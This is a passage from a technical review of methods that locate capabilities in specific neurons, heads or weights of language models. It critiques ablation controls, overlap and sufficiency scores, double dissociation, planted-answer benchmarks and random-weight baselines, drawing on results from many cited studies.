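| Baichuan 2 7B | 46.0 | 28.9 | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 22.8 | 26.0 | 33.0 |

Random neurons had almost no effect, so both ends of the ranking matter. The mixture's advantage is weaker evidence for the paper's idea that performance depends on an interaction between supportive and inhibitory neurons. The researchers tried 11 mixtures, from all bad neurons to all good ones, and reported the best one for each task. Since both extremes were among the 11, the best mixture could hardly do worse than either group alone. For a fair comparison, the researchers would need to choose the mixture on one set of questions and measure its effect on another.

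The same study compares four tasks: recognising names, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning. Some neurons belonged to the good or bad sets of more than one task. When Li and colleagues intervened on 100 of these shared neurons, accuracy fell by 38.5 per cent in Llama 2 7B, 53.0 per cent in Baichuan 2 7B and 14.5 per cent in Llama 2 13B. The fall in Baichuan was almost the same as the 54.2 per cent for neurons chosen separately for each task. In all four tasks the model chooses one of four letters, so the shared neurons may have more to do with multiple-choice questions than with language or reasoning.

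The researchers then removed the shared neurons and found that the remaining ones mostly affected their own task, which they take as a sign of task-specific abilities. This result shows that some neurons have fairly specific effects, but not that the tasks as a whole depend on separate neurons, because the comparison leaves out the shared ones.

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, go further and reduce a neuron's score each time it recurs. Their method, QRNCA, starts with integrated gradients on multiple-choice questions. It then multiplies each neuron's score by

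log( number of questions / (number of questions that select the neuron + 1) )

With 552 questions, the factor is 5.6 for a neuron selected for only one question and 1.7 for a neuron selected for 100. The second neuron therefore needs a score more than three times as high to rank equally. The method also removes any neuron selected for more than 30 per cent of the questions, and keeps about 12 to 17 neurons per question.

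This is a reasonable way to remove answer-format neurons. Chen and colleagues found that some of the removed neurons promote the option letters B and C, and others promote punctuation or common words. But the filter can't distinguish these from neurons that the model uses for several subjects, such as biology and chemistry, so it may remove those too.

The researchers evaluated the method on Llama 2 7B by doubling the selected neurons or setting them to zero. They divided the change in the probability of the right answer on related questions by the change on unrelated ones, so a ratio of 1 means no specificity. For school subjects such as biology and physics, the results were:

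| Version of the method | Doubled | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty for recurrence | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| With the penalty, but common neurons included | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Full method | 4.4 | 5.6 |

The full method is clearly the best for editing the model's answers in biology without affecting physics, but the version without the penalty is more informative about whether the model uses separate neurons for the two subjects. When the researchers set the neurons found by that version to zero, the model's performance fell almost equally on related and unrelated questions.

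Because of the filter, low overlap is not evidence that capabilities use separate neurons, but high overlap is stronger evidence that they share them. Even after filtering, the neurons for any two of the six school subjects overlapped by 35 to 49 per cent, with biology and geography overlapping most. The neurons located for facts in six languages overlapped by only 2 to 13 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that individual neurons tend to store concepts from several subjects but only one language. However, the subjects may overlap because all their questions are in English. Asking the biology questions in French and the chemistry questions in Russian would show how much of the overlap remains without a shared language.

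## Switching neurons off to see which capability suffers

Overlap scores compare lists of neurons, so they can't show whether the model would behave differently without the neurons on a list. Ablation tests this directly. A researcher switches off the neurons attributed to arithmetic, then gives the model arithmetic and recall questions. If the model needs those neurons only for arithmetic, only its arithmetic should get worse.

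The researcher can also do the opposite, keeping the located neurons and removing everything else. The share of the behaviour that survives is the set's sufficiency, which Arora and colleagues call faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the share that disappears when the researcher removes only the located set:

comprehensiveness = (m(M) − m(M∖C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance, M is the intact model, M∖C is the model without the located set C, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated.

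A set of neurons can have high sufficiency without high comprehensiveness, or the reverse. If either of two groups of neurons can do addition on its own, each group has a sufficiency of 1 and a comprehensiveness of 0. A neuron that detects the plus sign may have a comprehensiveness near 1, because the model can't add without it, but its sufficiency would be near 0.

Sufficiency can also reveal similarities that overlap misses. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, located a circuit for each of ten tasks in five models. Their circuits are small sets of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Five tasks were "formal", such as choosing between "is" and "are", and five were "functional", such as keeping track of which object is in which box. The researchers then tested how well the model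 did each task with only another task's circuit working normally. These are the median results:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap of the circuits (J) | Share of performance one circuit recovers on the other's task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlaps hardly distinguish formal from functional tasks. The transfer test does, although transfer is weak even within a group. Each circuit recovers at least 85 per cent of the performance on its own task but usually little more than 10 per cent on another task of the same kind, so a circuit for one grammatical task is far from a general language module.

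### Zero, average or swapped activations

The result of an ablation can depend on whether the replacement value is zero, the neuron's average or its value on another input. Suppose a model is adding 86 and 80, and three neurons each have an activation of 10. One neuron is always on. Another is active on every sum but on no other text. The last is active only on sums with a result between 150 and 180, which make up a tenth of the sums in the dataset. The table shows how far each replacement moves the activation:

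| Neuron | Zero | Average over sums | Average over sums and other text in equal parts | Value on a sum with a result outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active on every sum | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Active for results from 150 to 180 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |

Zeroing changes all three neurons equally, so the damage it causes doesn't show what information a neuron carries. This is why Yavuz's always-on neurons looked important when he zeroed them but unimportant when he swapped in their values from other questions. Swapping singles out the neuron for a particular result, but it would miss the one that is active on every sum, which might be what makes the model calculate at all.

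Hanna and colleagues also object that activations are rarely exactly zero. Zeroing many of them can put the model in a state that never occurs on real text, and performance may fall for that reason alone. Replacing activations with their averages is less harmful, and values from another input are at least ones the neurons really take. But swapped values can also push the model towards the wrong answer, as in Han and colleagues' ablations.

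### What to compare the damage with

A drop in performance means little without a comparison, because removing enough of any model will break it. The minimum comparison is with removing a random set of units of the same size. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated the top 0.5 per cent of units for a grammatical phenomenon, accuracy fell by 5.3 points, compared with 1.0 for random units. When they ablated the top 5 per cent, it fell by 15.2 points, compared with 12.7 for random units. The larger ablation had a bigger effect, but it is much weaker evidence that the selected units matter for the phenomenon, because removing random units did almost as much damage.

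Random sets should also have the same number of neurons in each layer as the located set, since some layers are more fragile than others. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) used this control for neurons that respond to parts of speech. Disabling 5,228 of them, 1.1 per cent of the model's neurons, changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41.2 per cent of cases. Disabling random neurons in the same layers changed it in only 3.6 per cent.

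The difference is large, but it only shows that these neurons matter for something. A model that had started producing nonsense would also change the grammatical category of its next word. To show that the neurons are specific to grammar, the researchers would need to test an unrelated capability and check that the model still writes fluently.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) selects the same proportion of parameters from every layer and component, so that damage to one fragile layer cannot explain the result. This may exclude important parameters if a capability is concentrated in a few layers.

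Studies leave out the control for activation size more often than any other. Zeroing a neuron with an activation of 50 removes much more from the model than zeroing one with an activation of 0.5, and many attribution methods tend to select neurons with large activations. Most randomly chosen neurons have small activations, so zeroing the located set can do more damage than zeroing a random set, even if the located neurons have nothing to do with the capability.

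### Sentences against non-words

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the human brain. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND", and compared the size of each unit's activation. Their units are coordinates of a layer's output, not feed-forward neurons, and Llama 3 8B has 131,072 of them. They ranked the units by

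t = (mean on sentences − mean on non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations for the two kinds of text, and then ablated the top 1 per cent.

Mistral 7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so with a random 1 per cent of its units switched off. With the language units switched off instead, it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Across ten models, switching off language units that made up as little as 0.125 per cent of all units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

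AlKhamissi and colleagues then looked for units for demanding reasoning by contrasting hard sums with easy ones. To find units for social inference, they contrasted stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph, map or sign. They expected ablating the reasoning units to do the most harm on difficult mathematics questions, and ablating the social inference units to do the most harm on questions about false beliefs. This happened in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social inference.

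The failures don't show that the other models lack specialised units, because the contrasts were much weaker than the one for language. The hard sums used numbers from 100 to 200 and the easy ones numbers from 1 to 20, so units that respond to three-digit numbers would have been selected as reasoning units. The social inference contrast used only ten stories of each kind. If no unit distinguished between the two kinds, about 1 per cent of units would still have a t-value above 2.55 by chance, and the method would select those.

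The language experiment lacks an unrelated task that the model can still do with its language units switched off. Some people with damage to the brain's language areas can still do arithmetic and reason about other people. But AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand any question posed in words, and so can't do any verbal task. Their experiment therefore shows that the models need these units, but not that they need them only for language.

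### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues suggest that the collapse could instead come from outlier units. Language models are known to contain a few units with values up to 20 times those of others in the same layer. Even storing these values imprecisely badly harms performance, let alone setting them to zero. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on activation differences is likely to select these units because of their size, in which case the language network could be a handful of outliers whose removal would harm every capability.

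Random sets are a poor control for this. If ten of the 131,072 units were outliers, a random 1 per cent of all units would miss all ten about 90 per cent of the time.

However, the objection is more convincing about the ablation than about the selection. The t-statistic divides a unit's difference between conditions by its own variability, so multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 leaves t unchanged. An outlier would rank highly only if its activation were consistently larger on sentences. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units in a similar way, and their random-label control also suggests that large activations alone aren't enough for a unit to be selected. But some outliers may well respond consistently to sentences, and a few would be enough to explain the damage.

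AlKhamissi and colleagues could test this by leaving the outliers intact, ablating the remaining language units, and using random units of similar activation size as the control. Setting units to their average activation instead of zero would also help. Leaving out the outliers might not be enough, though, because a located set might also contain critical neurons that are not outliers. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that changing a handful of critical neurons can cripple a model's language abilities, and that these neurons were not outliers in scale.

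### Seven tasks, before and after removing shared neurons

Testing several capabilities makes it easier to detect neurons whose removal harms everything. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) used GSM8K (mathematics), MedQA (medicine), PIQA (everyday physics), WMT19 (translation) and three sets of legal questions. They scored attention and feed-forward units by multiplying each unit's activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability and averaging the result over the training questions. They then zeroed the top 0.5 per cent of units.

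In three of the seven models, zeroing the units for one task mostly harmed only that task. In the other four, zeroing many of the sets brought performance on nearly every task close to zero. When the researchers left the units shared by all seven sets switched on and zeroed only the rest of each set, the damage was largely limited to that set's own task in these models too.

| Model | Units per set | Units in all seven sets | Damage mostly limited to the source task |
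|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | At once |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4,945 | 359 (7%) | At once |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9,338 | 1,310 (14%) | At once |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 (6%) | After removal |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 (6%) | After removal |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5,488 | 1,078 (20%) | After removal, except for two sets |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,570 | 2,055 (37%) | After removal, except for one set |

Onami and colleagues conclude that every model contains "genuinely task-specific neurons". Removing the shared units is a reasonable correction if the claim is that some units matter for one task and not for the others. The test could still have failed, because some of the remaining units were in several, though not all, of the seven sets, and zeroing them could have harmed other tasks.

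Using the removal as evidence that the capabilities depend on separate neurons is circular, as it was in the similar experiment by Li and colleagues. In Llama, legal questions and mathematics problems shared at least 2,055 of the 5,570 units that mattered most.

Removing the shared units also makes the sets smaller, and zeroing a smaller set does more specific damage anyway. When Onami and colleagues zeroed the top 1 per cent, performance fell to nearly zero on all tasks in every model. When they zeroed the top 0.3 per cent, some sets did specific damage even with the shared units left in. For Llama, the removal shrank the set by 37 per cent, which might have made the damage more specific whichever units were removed. A fair control would remove the same number of high-scoring units that are not shared. For the Qwen models, the removal shrank the sets by only 6 per cent, so size is an unlikely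 explanation and the shared units probably did cause the wider damage.

The puzzling case is Gemma 3, where 1,310 units ranked among the most important for all seven tasks. Yet zeroing one task's whole set, including these shared units, left the other six tasks largely unharmed. The scores may overstate the importance of the shared units, or other units may be able to replace them.

A more basic problem is that the accuracies evidently depend a great deal on whether the model answers in the expected form. PIQA questions have two options, so a model that had lost all knowledge of physics but still answered would get about half of them right. Zeroing the PIQA units in Llama lowered its accuracy from 83 per cent to zero, so it must have stopped giving valid answers. GPT-OSS got only 11 per cent right when intact and 23 per cent after the ablation. In 19 of the 49 combinations of model and task,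 the model scored higher with random units zeroed than with none, sometimes by more than 20 points. Units that respond to the template of one dataset could therefore look like units for law or medicine.

### Stable rankings that fail the causal test

In July 2026, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, asked whether a method that ranks neurons consistently also ranks them correctly. Their units are rows of weight matrices in attention and feed-forward blocks, all in a single ranking. For each method they zeroed the 30 per cent of rows that it ranked least important, and in another run the 30 per cent that it ranked most important. A good ranking should give a large gap:

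validity gap = perplexity without the most important rows − perplexity without the least important rows

They compared random, weight-based and activation-based rankings with two attribution methods in five models. One was integrated gradients. The other was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the output as CRANE does. They also calculated how well the ranking from eight text samples correlated with the ranking from 128. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

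| Ranking method | Rank correlation between 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity without the "least important" rows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights × activations (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

A model that gave every token in Llama 3's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000, so the two most stable methods discarded rows that the model can't work without. Repeating either method on new data would not have revealed this, because the ranking would have been almost the same.

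The comparison is slightly unfair to activation-based scores because rows from all layers are ranked together. Some layers have larger activations than others, and this alone could decide which rows come last. The table shows that a stable ranking can be badly wrong. This doesn't mean that instability is a good sign, since LRP had the least stable ranking and did worse than integrated gradients.

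Eswar and colleagues then applied the methods to refusal. They looked for rows that favour openings such as "Sure" over "I must decline", and do so more on harmful requests than on matched harmless ones. Zeroing these rows should make the model refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the refusal rate for hateful and criminal requests from at most 49 per cent to between 82 and 95 per cent, while the model refused no more than 8 per cent of the harmless requests. Zeroing rows with high mean activation instead lowered refusal of hateful requests from 49 to 12 per cent.

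As a control, they zeroed random rows with the same number in each layer. These are the refusal rates in per cent, for rows located with LRP:

| Type of request | Located rows zeroed | Random rows in the same layers zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81 | 27 |
| Crime | 93 | 26 |
| Adult content | 50 | 4 |
| Medical | 77 | 0.3 |
| Legal | 56 | 0.5 |

Eswar and colleagues call this result "specific", meaning that these particular rows matter and not only the layers they are in, and the control supports this well. But zeroing the rows also harms other capabilities. To get the model to refuse medical and legal requests, the researchers had to zero about 10 per cent of all rows, and the model then solved none of the GSM8K problems. Even the edits for hate and crime lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 22 to 34 points.

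They also found that integrated gradients and LRP selected mostly different rows (J of 0.03 to 0.06), yet zeroing either set made the models refuse. They conclude that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace". The result suggests that compliance depends on many rows and that damaging any of several small sets is enough to disrupt it. This differs from redundancy in which several groups of neurons can each do the same work, because a model with spare rows for complying with requests would have kept complying after losing one set.

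### Successful edits and locations

Earlier work on facts undermined the idea that a successful edit proves researchers have found where a behaviour is located. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing, a method for finding the layers that restore a fact, doesn't identify the best feed-forward layers to edit to change that fact.

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that methods for editing facts could also change grammatical behaviour, such as whether a noun agrees with its determiner. This makes their success with facts poor evidence that the edited weights store knowledge, since the weights may only affect which word the model outputs.

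### Attention heads for mathematics

Some of the clearest evidence of specificity comes from attention heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) zeroed five of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 41 points, but the average on four general benchmarks fell by only one. In Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K accuracy fell by 60 points and the general average by one.

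They found the heads by ablation alone. In each of 100 runs they zeroed a random subset of heads and recorded the model's accuracy, y. They then estimated the effect xⱼ of every head j, with an L1 penalty, from

y = β₀ + Σⱼ Φⱼxⱼ + error

where Φⱼ is 1 if the run ablated head j and 0 if it didn't, and β₀ is the baseline accuracy. The equation assumes that the effects of several heads simply add up, so it could miss heads that can replace each other.

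The result also holds on a second dataset. Switching off the heads located on GSM8K lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60 points, and switching off the heads located on arithmetic lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 37. The two sets of five heads had only two in common, an overlap score J of 0.25, but switching off those two alone lowered GSM8K accuracy by 35 points. The overlap score gives every head equal weight, so it understates the agreement here.

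These heads don't matter just because they help to write long solutions, which GSM8K requires and the general benchmarks don't, since the arithmetic test has no long solutions either. Nikankin and colleagues had independently identified the same two heads and found that they attend to the first and second number in a sum. The heads are necessary but far from sufficient, since the model did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads but removed most of the others.

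Bair and colleagues filtered out "universal heads" before measuring specificity. Zeroing one of these heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on the general benchmarks. As with the shared units in the legal study, filtering out these heads helps to find specific components, but mathematics still depends on them.

Whether a head appears specific to one capability can depend on which unrelated tasks are tested. In two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, zeroing a single head reduced performance on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, to chance and left three general benchmarks almost unchanged. Performance on the exam questions of MMLU also fell to chance, so Bair and colleagues concluded that the head is involved in multiple-choice knowledge questions in general. Without the MMLU result, the head would have appeared specific to hazardous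 knowledge.

### When removal helps

Removing a component can also improve a model's performance. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for up to three attention heads whose removal would improve performance on a given task, then tested the choice on new questions. Performance improved for all 12 combinations of model and task. Most gains were small, but SmolLM3's arithmetic score rose from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent.

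They explain how this could happen with a toy model trained on two tasks that disagree about an input U, which is randomly 1 or −1. In task A the model should ignore U, while in task B it should multiply U by a. The other inputs cause no conflict. If the model gives U the weight t in both tasks, the total squared error is

t² + (a − t)²

which is lowest at t = a/2, with an error of a²/4 on each task. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training can concentrate this compromise in one head. Removing the head sets t to zero, so the error on task A falls from a²/4 to zero, while the error on task B rises from a²/4 to a².

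The head clearly belongs to task B when judged by ablation. But its weight is a compromise between the tasks, and training on task B alone would have doubled that weight. The damage from removing a component therefore doesn't show which capabilities shaped it. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that their toy model explains the gains in real language models.

### Double dissociation

If removing a set of neurons harms arithmetic and spares recall, arithmetic may just be more fragile, and any damage of that size might have had the same effect. Neuropsychologists have the same problem with patients who have lost one ability and kept another, so they look for a double dissociation, which a difference in fragility can't explain. For neurons, this means that removing one set harms arithmetic and spares recall, while removing another harms recall and spares arithmetic.

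A double dissociation still doesn't prove that the capabilities have separate modules. Suppose four neurons contribute to both arithmetic and recall, and the model needs a total contribution of at least 5 to answer correctly:

| Neurons removed | Left for arithmetic | Left for recall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8 | 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 | Both work |
| 1 and 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Only recall works |
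| 3 and 4 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Only arithmetic works |

The dissociation is perfect, even though every neuron contributes to both capabilities. The threshold makes neurons that contribute more to one capability look as if they contribute only to that one.

The network in *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) pronounced written words by way of their meaning and had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. Even so, damage in one place mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, and damage in another mainly impaired the reading of concrete ones. Plaut also compared many lesions of equal size and found that their effects varied, so a pair of individual cases could be misleading. This is a reason to repeat ablations in language models with several versions of the located set of neurons, for example sets found using different halves of the data.

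Published ablations of language neurons are often convincing in only one direction, like CRANE's result for Vietnamese. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested both directions for Chinese and English in 17 models, using gradient times activation to locate the neurons and 44 new sentences per language to measure the damage. Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in every model, but in 12 of the 17, removing the English neurons did not clearly harm English more than Chinese.

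The study also reports a combined measure, which was significantly positive in all 17 models:

interaction = (damage to Chinese − damage to English, without the Chinese neurons) + (damage to English − damage to Chinese, without the English neurons)

This sum can be positive even when only the first bracket is positive. If removing the Chinese neurons harms Chinese by 5 units more than English, and removing the English neurons harms both languages equally, the interaction is 5, but there is no double dissociation. Using a different attribution method reversed the asymmetry between the two languages. The only claim that held under both methods was that most models have some language-specific structure that researchers can locate.

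## Checking the tests where the answer is known

Cohesiveness and separability need to be checked on cases where the right answer is known, because nobody knows which neurons are the correct ones in an ordinary model. Researchers can create such a case by planting information in chosen neurons. They can also scramble the model or the labels so that there is nothing to find, or deliberately add errors to a correct set of neurons and check that the score gets worse.

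### Planting the answer

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, wrote new information into neurons of their own choice, then tested whether five attribution methods could find them. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which the models' training data didn't cover. For each sentence they took a fresh copy of the model, chose 0.1 or 1 per cent of its feed-forward neurons at random, and trained only the output vectors vᵢ of those neurons until the model could recite the sentence. Each method then selected a fixed share of the neurons in every layer, and its score was

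recall = planted neurons selected / all planted neurons

The best method, Hard Concrete, learns a mask over all neurons at once, switching off as many as it can while the model still recites the sentence. When the sentence was planted in 0.1 per cent of neurons and the method selected 0.5 per cent, its recall was above 80 per cent in three of four models, compared with 0.5 per cent for random selection. A second mask-based method, Slimming, also did well. Integrated gradients and zeroing neurons one at a time did clearly worse, and a score based on activations did worst overall. All five methods were far better than chance.

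Recall doesn't count neurons that were wrongly selected. In a model with 100,000 neurons, a recall of 80 per cent would mean that the 500 selected neurons included 80 of the 100 planted ones. The other 420 would be wrong, and the Jaccard index (J) between the selected and planted sets would be 80/520 = 0.15. Much of this error comes from the cutoff, since selecting 500 neurons when only 100 were planted makes at least 400 of them wrong.

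In a second benchmark, Chang and colleagues ablated the neurons located for passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training, such as poems and addresses. In the table, the first number in each cell is the fall in the share of correctly recited tokens for the target passage, in percentage points, and the second is the fall for other memorised passages:

| Model | Hard Concrete, top 0.1% | Hard Concrete, top 0.5% | Integrated gradients, top 0.5% |
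|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 34.6 / 2.4 | 57.1 / 4.8 | 40.8 / 3.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29.0 / 3.7 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 30.3 / 2.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 29.2 / 3.8 | 57.7 / 14.7 | 32.3 / 4.9 |

The two benchmarks rank the methods consistently by damage to the target passage but not by specificity, so the consistency that Chang and colleagues point out is only partial. At the top 0.5 per cent, integrated gradients had the highest ratio of target damage to other damage among the methods tested on each model, though only narrowly in GPT-2 XL. Someone choosing by specificity at this cutoff would therefore have picked integrated gradients, which recovered fewer planted neurons than the mask-based methods.

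Part of the difference comes from how much damage each method does. Hard Concrete's top 0.1 per cent harmed the target about as much as integrated gradients' top 0.5 per cent. At those levels, integrated gradients were more specific than Hard Concrete only in Pythia 2.8B.

Some attributions may also be correct even though ablating the neurons damages other passages. Ablating the neurons attributed to one address often harmed other addresses, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may use shared neurons for related passages. The planted benchmark can't test this because it uses a separate copy of the model for each sentence.

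### Whether the scores predict recovery

To use cohesiveness and separability as stand-ins for accuracy, researchers would need to know whether methods that score well on them also recover more of the planted neurons. Chang and colleagues don't report this comparison, but their set-up could be extended to make it. A team could train a chosen set of neurons on the same facts in several wordings, then measure each method's cohesiveness across wordings and its recall of the planted set. If the team planted a second group of facts in a set that shared, say, 30 per cent of its neurons with the first, it would also know the correct separability.

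Such a study would need many methods, because two unrelated scores can rank a few methods similarly by chance. With five methods, the two rankings would be identical once in 120 times, and would differ by at most one swap of adjacent methods once in 24 times.

### Why a planted answer may be easier to find

Chang and colleagues froze everything in their models except a few neurons, so all new learning had to happen in those neurons. Ordinary training can spread a capability over many neurons that also serve other purposes. Chang and colleagues also distributed the planted neurons evenly across the layers, and each method selected the same share of neurons from every layer. Recall was lower overall when the methods could choose freely from the whole model. An equal share per layer may be a poor assumption for learned capabilities, since Han and colleagues found reasoning neurons concentrated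 in the middle and late layers.

Planting may make the search harder in one respect. Training changed only the output vectors, so whether a planted neuron was active on the sentence depended largely on weights that this training left unchanged. This probably puts scores based on activation at a disadvantage.

The planted neurons are also an imperfect answer key, because Chang and colleagues can't guarantee that every neuron they trained contributes to the recitation. A method that misses a planted neuron with no effect loses recall even though it hasn't made a mistake. All five methods had higher recall with 0.1 per cent of neurons planted than with 1 per cent, possibly because the model had to use nearly all of the smaller set.

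In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted information more realistically. They continued training two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split these people into six groups. The ordinary text could change all the weights, but each group's details could change only that group's own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Including ordinary text addresses one of their criticisms of the earlier benchmark, which trained the chosen neurons without general language modelling alongside.

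However, Boglioni and colleagues assign individual weights rather than whole neurons to the groups, so their models are unsuitable for testing neuron attribution directly. If a neuron's output vector has 4,096 entries, about 205 of them belong to each of the six groups. Almost every neuron therefore stores something about every group, and a correct neuron attribution could return the same neurons for all six, giving a separability of zero.

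They used the models to test methods of unlearning, which means removing information from a trained model. They scored each method by the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct set had changed more, or more in the expected direction, than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. In the smaller model, SimNPO suppressed e-mail addresses almost as well as a method that had been told the correct weights. But SimNPO scored only 0.515 for locating the correct weights, compared with 0.915 for the informed method, even though they used whichever of several ways of scoring the changes was most favourable to each method. Hase and colleagues had argued that a successful edit doesn't show where information is stored, and the same holds in this model, where the correct weights are known.

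When researchers plant information in a model, they choose where it goes, but the model still learns how to use it. In a fully hand-built model, they also specify the computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, scores them on a collection of models called InterpBench by how well they rank the correct components above the others.

Even when researchers know exactly how a model works, they can disagree about which set of components is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Either component alone gives the right output when the other is set to zero. The sets {A}, {B} and {A, B} are therefore equally faithful, and choosing the smallest still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Changing one component at a time favours {A,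 B}, because when X is 0, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output, and only {A, B} accounts for both effects. A benchmark that used {A, B} as its answer key would give a method that returned only A a recall of 50 per cent, even though A alone is enough for the task.

### Analysing a model with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes checking language model analyses in an equivalent way, by running the complete analysis on a model that can't contain the mechanism, such as a copy with random weights.

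Let T be the result for the trained model, for example a probe's accuracy, and let B be the number of random copies. Then

p = (1 + number of random copies with a result of at least T) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to linear probes. On 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT told positive from negative better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT, although the advantage over the copies grew towards the later layers. Probes can work on a random network because it still passes on which words were in the text, and a word like "awful" is good evidence of a negative review. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

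A third experiment kept the trained input vectors and randomised only the layers above them. In Pythia-160M, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.45 before the first layer. The random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers ended with a clearly higher R² than the random ones. So the model seems to learn something about geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

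Similar problems affect the features of sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which highlighted words activated it. The scores were often similar for trained and random weights, especially in the larger models. When the researchers replaced the input vectors with fresh noise for every word, the scores fell to about chance, so the descriptions depended on regularities in the text. Features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few particular words, whereas those in trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, a difference the description scores did not reflect.

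Neuron attribution is open to the same mistake. Suppose a researcher takes a model with random weights and ranks its neurons by how much their mean activation differs between arithmetic and other text. The model can't add, but some of its neurons will happen to respond to the digits in arithmetic prompts. The ranking would select many of these neurons on each of two arithmetic datasets, and others on a dataset about capital cities. Cohesiveness and separability could both be well above chance.

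Gradient-based scores have this problem too, because they partly depend on whether a neuron's output vector happens to point towards the answer tokens, and all multiple-choice datasets share the answers A to D. The useful figure is therefore how much higher the two scores are in the trained model than in its random copies.

A score that is just as high with random weights has nothing to do with a learned capability. If the score disappears, that shows only that the neurons reflect something the model learned, which may be how to answer with a letter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists partly trained models as a possible control. A copy that had learned to answer with a letter but still couldn't add would be a closer comparison. Han and colleagues' GPT-2 control is similar, because GPT-2 is trained but fails most of the tasks.

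Another control on that list is a random rotation of the activations, which preserves all the information in a layer but mixes every coordinate with all the others. Applied to the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, it would test whether individual neurons predict a capability better than random mixtures of neurons do. If the best 100 rotated coordinates predicted arithmetic as well as the best 100 neurons, the neurons' accuracy would not be evidence that arithmetic is located in individual neurons.

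### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling the capability labels removes the signal from the data but leaves the trained model unchanged. The researcher mixes the arithmetic and recall prompts, labels them at random, and repeats the attribution. In the grammar study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, a similar control reduced the overlap between halves of the data to chance. A method that ranks neurons by mean activation alone would do badly on this test, because if both halves contain the same mixture of prompts, it would select nearly the same highly active neurons from each regardless of the labels, and cohesiveness would stay high.

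The permutation test, which leaves the located sets unchanged, can't show whether the attribution method used the labels at all.

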